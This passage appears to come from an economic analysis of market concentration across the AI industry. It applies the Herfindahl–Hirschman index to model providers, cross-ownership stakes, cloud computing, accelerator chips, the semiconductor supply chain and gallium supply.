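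A single HHI reading can't settle the dispute, because the index ignores which firm holds which share. If the firms with 19 and 15 percent of usage traded places, the score would stay at 1,149. Something like this happened with revenue in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of the year, of which Anthropic had $9 billion. By August it was $105 billion, with about $65 billion going to Anthropic. If the two firms are treated as a market of their own, the HHI fell only from 5,800 to about 5,280, even though Anthropic's share rose from 30 percent to more than 60 percent.

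The index can test the forecast that the advantages of scale will concentrate the market. If they do, the score should rise over several years on any sensible measure of sales, whichever company leads. Du's series has fallen so far, but it starts close to a monopoly, so the first serious rivals were bound to lower it. Akimitsu's index of releases has stayed near 500 since 2022, and would probably stay there even if sales became more concentrated, since organizations can keep releasing models that few people buy. The test needs a consistent revenue-based series, and the figures for one have only just begun to appear.

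Estimates of what the scores mean for prices are no firmer. Demirer and colleagues put the short-run price elasticity at just above 1, though they call this preliminary. With an elasticity of 1, Cournot's model implies an average margin of 11 percent for a score of 1,149 and 21 percent for 2,086. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, and concluded that closed developers keep pricing power. But this estimate compares different models, and better models both cost more and attract more users. If it were the elasticity of the whole market, Cournot's model would give a firm with a 19 percent share a margin of about 300 percent of its price, which is impossible.

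### A hypothetical merger

Suppose the largest provider on OpenRouter, with 19 percent of usage, merged with one that had 15 percent. The HHI would rise by 2 × 19 × 15, or 570 points, from 1,149 to 1,719. The new HHI is below 1,800, so the agencies' main test would not apply. But the merged firm would have 34 percent of the market, so the agencies would presume the merger unlawful under the 30 percent test.

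It might well fail the main test too. The figure of 1,149 is a lower bound because of the residual, and another 82 points from the unnamed providers would take the merged market past 1,800.

The choice of data matters more for small deals. On OpenRouter's shares, the largest provider could buy a rival with 10 percent of the market without meeting either test, unless the residual is large. The HHI would rise by 380, to 1,529, and the merged firm would have 29 percent. On Du's shares, OpenAI would trigger the presumption by buying any rival with more than 1.5 percent. In a real case, the agencies would demand sales records from the firms, and lawyers would dispute which records describe the market.

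### Stakes in rivals

The ordinary HHI treats firms as either separate or merged, but some of the largest AI companies own stakes in their competitors. Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified HHI in 2000 that accounts for such stakes.

When a firm in Cournot's model makes one more unit, it also lowers the price its rivals get, which it normally has no reason to care about. If it owns a fraction t of a rival, it bears that fraction of the rival's loss and holds back a little. With shares a and b for the owner and the rival, the owner's margin rises from a/ε to

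(a + t × b)/ε

Weighting this by the owner's share a, as in the derivation of the HHI, adds t × a × b to the index. This applies to a passive stake, which gives the owner no say in how the rival behaves.

Google's stake in Anthropic is of this kind. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Google holds 13.4 percent of the company, all in non-voting shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If Google had 15 percent of the market and Anthropic had 19 percent, the stake would add 0.134 × 15 × 19, or 38 points, compared with 570 for a full merger. With an elasticity of 2, Google's margin would rise from 7.5 to 8.8 percent.

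The effect is larger when shares are measured by revenue. If Google earned the $13 billion from the earlier calculation, it would have about 32 percent of the market and Anthropic 40, and the same stake would add about 170 points. The agencies set their 100-point threshold for mergers, so it doesn't apply directly to a stake, but an effect of this size is hard to dismiss.

Votes would change the result completely. If Google could dictate Anthropic's decisions with the same 13.4 percent, it would want Anthropic to sell less and leave customers to Gemini, because other shareholders would bear most of the cost. The margin on Anthropic's sales would then reflect its own share plus Google's share divided by t. In the example with 15 and 19 percent, the addition to the index comes to

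(0.134 + 1/0.134) × 15 × 19 ≈ 2,165

This is almost four times the effect of a full merger, in which Google would bear all of Anthropic's losses. The lack of votes is therefore the most important fact about the stake, and the exact percentage is secondary.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is slightly larger, at 14.6 percent, and also carries no votes. The formula multiplies the stake by both companies' market shares, so the stake adds little if Amazon sells few models of its own. If Amazon's Nova models had 1 percent of the market and Anthropic had 19 percent, the stake would add less than 3 points.

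The modified index covers only the profits that come with ownership. Google also rents computing power to Anthropic and keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud, so it loses less than the formula implies when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". A rival with that information could more easily match Anthropic's prices instead of undercutting them, even if it owned no shares.

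## Cloud computing and AI chips

Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and most of these buy the bulk of their AI chips from Nvidia. Each step in this supply chain has its own HHI. Akimitsu gives 1,410 for cloud computing and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### The cloud score

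Akimitsu's cloud score of 1,410 is based on figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 29, 20 and 13 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. The squares of these shares are 841, 400 and 169, which add up to exactly 1,410, so the score leaves out every other firm.

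The fourth-largest firm, Alibaba, had only 4 percent of the market, so the firms outside the top three added at most 38 × 4, or 152, points to the HHI. The top three shares alone don't rule out a highly concentrated market, because the other 38 percent could belong to two firms with 13 percent each and one with 12, which would bring the HHI to 1,892.

Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Synergy's shares for the third quarter of 2026 and names many more firms.

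| Firms | Shares (percent) | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 26, 19, 16 | 1,293 | 1,293 |
| Alibaba, Oracle | 4 each | 32 | 1,325 |
| SpaceX | 3 | 9 | 1,334 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2 each | 12 | 1,346 |
| Twelve others | about 1 each | 12 | 1,358 |

The remaining 10 percent belongs to even smaller firms and can add about 10 points at most, so the HHI is about 1,360, equivalent to 7.4 equal firms. Synergy rounds market shares to whole percentages, which could move the leaders' total by about 60 points either way, nearly as much as all the smaller firms add. The five largest firms' total fell from 1,435 to 1,325 in a year, mainly because Amazon lost three percentage points of market share and Google gained three.

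The worldwide total also combines markets that barely overlap. Seven of the named firms are Chinese and together have about 10 percent of it. If they sold only in China and the others sold nothing there, the HHI outside China would be about 1,650.

The index can be higher in a single country than worldwide. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of cloud services in July 2025 and found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 percent of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and Google between 5 and 10 percent. The lowest of these shares give a score of at least 30² + 30² + 5², or 1,825, and the highest allow a score of up to 3,400. US agencies would therefore call the UK market highly concentrated, although the worldwide score is well below their threshold.

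The CMA was more concerned about the difficulty of switching providers than about market shares. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched in a year. Amazon and Microsoft charged customers for moving data out, technical differences made it costly to rebuild software on another cloud, and Microsoft's licensing terms made some of its software more expensive to run on rivals' clouds. The CMA recommended that its board consider special rules for both companies under a new digital markets law. These problems don't directly affect the HHI, because it depends only on market shares, which would stay the same if every customer were locked in.

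### Who owns the computing power

Cloud revenue is a weak proxy for AI computing capacity, because much of it comes from ordinary storage, databases and websites. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* reports that revenue from renting out graphics chips was growing by over 200 percent a year in late 2025, while the US cloud market as a whole grew by 27 percent. Cloud revenue also leaves out chips that a company uses itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta, one of the largest owners, has no cloud business.

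Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

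These figures give rough bounds on the HHI. If the four companies other than Google split their 46 percent equally, the HHI is at least 1,154. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are the four largest owners, so no other owner can have more than the smallest of them, which keeps the HHI below about 1,780.

The cloud score of 1,360 is within that range but covers a different set of firms. Amazon leads in cloud revenue and Google in chip ownership. OpenAI owns hardly any chips but was probably the largest user of them at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts its use at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, against 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, though the margins of error overlap widely. A regulator should look at ownership to see who could deny computing power to a rival, but use matters more for judging who can train the largest model.

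### From design software to lithography

Several industries contribute to an AI accelerator, a chip designed to train or run AI models, before a cloud company can install it. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialized software. A factory prints them on silicon, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest features. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, and a packaging plant joins the pieces. Akimitsu's figures, compiled in July 2026 from 2025 market data, show that only a few firms do each of these jobs.

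| Step | Leading share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74 percent (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57 percent (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90 percent (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100 percent (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |
| Accelerators | 86 percent (one firm) | not given | not given |

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all high-bandwidth memory. Shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would give an index of 4,174. The packaging score is the square of TSMC's share and leaves out the other 10 percent of the market, which could add at most 100 points.

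Akimitsu gives no HHI for accelerators, but Nvidia's 86 percent share is almost enough to calculate it. Nvidia contributes 86², or 7,396 points. The other 14 percent adds almost nothing if it is split among many tiny firms, and 14², or 196 points, if it belongs to one firm. The HHI is therefore between 7,396 and 7,592. In general, if the leader's share is s percent, the bounds differ by (100 − s)² points, which shrinks quickly as s approaches 100. With a leader at 50 percent, the difference would be 2,500 points.

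A combined share is much less informative than the individual shares of each firm. Akimitsu reports that five firms make 90 percent of silicon wafers, the discs on which factories print chips. If the five have equal shares, the squares of those shares add up to 1,620. If one firm has nearly all of the 90 percent, the total is close to 8,100.

By August 2026 Nvidia's share was about 90 percent, according to 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese news report on its competitors. That would put the HHI between 8,100 and 8,200. The report also puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75 percent, about 20 points above its closest competitor's. These figures don't fit Cournot's model, in which margins are proportional to market shares. Under that model, a rival with the other 10 percent of the market should have a margin of about 8 percent, not 55.

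The mismatch arises partly because reported margins use average rather than marginal costs and cover everything a company sells. The model also assumes identical products, while customers choose Nvidia partly for its software and networking equipment. The HHI correctly shows Nvidia's dominance but is nearly useless for predicting what its rivals can charge.

### Chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves

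Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. Until recently both companies kept nearly all of these chips in their own data centers, though customers could rent time on them. A market share based on chip sales leaves such chips out.

To see how much this matters, suppose that Nvidia's 86 percent covers only chips sold to others, and add TPUs as a new firm with a share t of the larger market. Everyone else's share shrinks by a factor of 1 − t, so the new HHI is

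(1 − t)² × old HHI + 10,000 × t²

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs had a capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 20 percent of the world total. According to Epoch AI's more recent *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held, total sales in that quarter were around 8 million H100-equivalents, and TPUs made up about a quarter of them.

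| Chips counted | Nvidia's share (percent) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to others only | 86 | 7,396–7,592 |
| With TPUs at 20 percent | 69 | about 5,130–5,260 |
| With TPUs at 25 percent | 65 | about 4,790–4,900 |
| With TPUs at 25 percent and Amazon's chips at 10 percent | 56 | about 3,850–3,930 |

The 10 percent for Amazon is only an illustration, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls its Trainium estimates the least certain in its data. Still, counting these chips can lower the score by more than 2,000 points, far more than the whole residual could add, though the score stays far above 1,800.

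The HHI also depends on whether we measure shares by computing power or by spending. Epoch AI values TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers, while the price of Nvidia's chips includes Nvidia's large margin. Suppose Nvidia sells 75 chips at $30,000 each, and Google obtains 25 equally powerful ones at $10,000 each. By computing power, the shares are 75 and 25 percent, and the HHI is 6,250. By spending, they are 90 and 10 percent, and the HHI is 8,200, because Nvidia's pricing power raises its measured share.

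TPUs belong in the same market as Nvidia's chips if customers could switch to them when Nvidia raised prices. When Google didn't sell TPUs, customers who wanted to own accelerators couldn't do that. In 2026, Google and Amazon began selling their chips to other companies, and Anthropic planned to buy TPUs in large numbers. An HHI of around 5,000 therefore describes the 2026 market better than one above 7,000. The case is weaker if Google can't get more chips made when demand rises, which depends on companies further up the supply chain.

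### Dependence between layers

Most of Nvidia's competitors need the same advanced packaging, and TSMC does about 90 percent of it. When customers move from Nvidia's chips to TPUs, the accelerator market becomes less concentrated, but an earthquake or a blockade that stopped TSMC would still halt production of both. Calculating the HHI separately for each layer of the supply chain can't capture this shared dependence.

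HHIs calculated separately for each layer also don't measure how firms in different layers affect each other's prices. Akimitsu cites the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolies can charge more than a single monopoly. For example, a monopoly chipmaker with no costs might sell to a monopoly cloud company that needs only one chip for each unit it sells. If buyers want 100 − P units at price P, the chipmaker would maximize its profit by charging 50. The cloud company would add its own margin and sell 25 units at 75. If the two merged, they would sell 50 units at 50. The merger would cut the price by a third, but the HHI would stay at 10,000 in both layers.

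With more firms in each layer, such a merger could instead do harm, because the combined company could refuse to supply its rivals or charge them more, which economists call foreclosure. The HHI does not account for this either, or for contracts that give a supplier some of the same power without a merger.

In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received financial stakes and rights to a share of revenue. Some had also obtained consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud. FTC staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to change clouds, limit other developers' access to computing power, and give the cloud companies sensitive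 information about competitors. The staff described these as risks and did not conclude that the deals had broken the law.

Since then, developers have spread their purchases more widely. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Anthropic now also rents capacity from SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models. This gives the developers more choice than the FTC's three partnerships suggest, but it also creates new ties between rivals. Synergy's cloud ranking lists Anthropic, with 2 percent of the market, as a competitor to Amazon, although Amazon is its supplier and one of its largest shareholders.

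Cen and colleagues record such links directly in a network where companies are points and arrows run from suppliers to customers. The network can show a company that many others depend on, or a loop in which money returns to where it started. For example, Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power. The researchers note that a loop can be a sign of a healthy industry or of circular financing that inflates the companies' value. The network alone isn't enough to tell which, but a list of market shares wouldn't show the loop.

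### What merger law can't reach

Merger rules can't lower an HHI score that didn't result from a merger. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, so agencies have no merger between rivals to block. Akimitsu adds that the most concentrated steps are abroad. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. He therefore expects governments to rely on export controls and industrial policy instead of antitrust.

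US antitrust law can reach foreign companies whose conduct affects American buyers. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the price of memory chips and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million. Prosecutors could bring charges again if today's three memory makers colluded, but no court can order a second company to build EUV machines.

A layer can also delay everything else without being concentrated. Akimitsu gives no HHI for electricity, because the bottleneck is the grid. A new US power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with less than two in 2008. Splitting every utility in half would lower concentration but wouldn't shorten that wait.

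### Gallium

Gallium is a metal used in some chips. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply, which gives a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 9,804 for 2025. Akimitsu calculates this from countries' shares rather than firms', much as Hirschman did for trade.

Gallium makes up very little of a chip's cost, so such a score doesn't imply expensive chips. If a product's recipe is fixed, a 1 percent rise in the price of an ingredient raises the product's cost by 1 percent times the ingredient's share of that cost. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $10 worth of gallium, doubling the price of gallium adds $10, or 0.1 percent, to the cost of the chip. A tenfold rise adds $90, or 0.9 percent. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip at all.

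A single profit-seeking seller of gallium could have enormous market power, because chipmakers would hardly buy less at ten times the price and the seller could keep raising it for a long time. We can't tell from an HHI based on countries' shares whether any seller has this power, because Chinese producers may compete with each other. But the Chinese government can restrict them all at once. It required export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for about a year.

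Other countries could produce gallium again. It is a byproduct of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminum. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. A new producer would face the same risk, so private companies may not build the capacity unless a government guarantees them a buyer.
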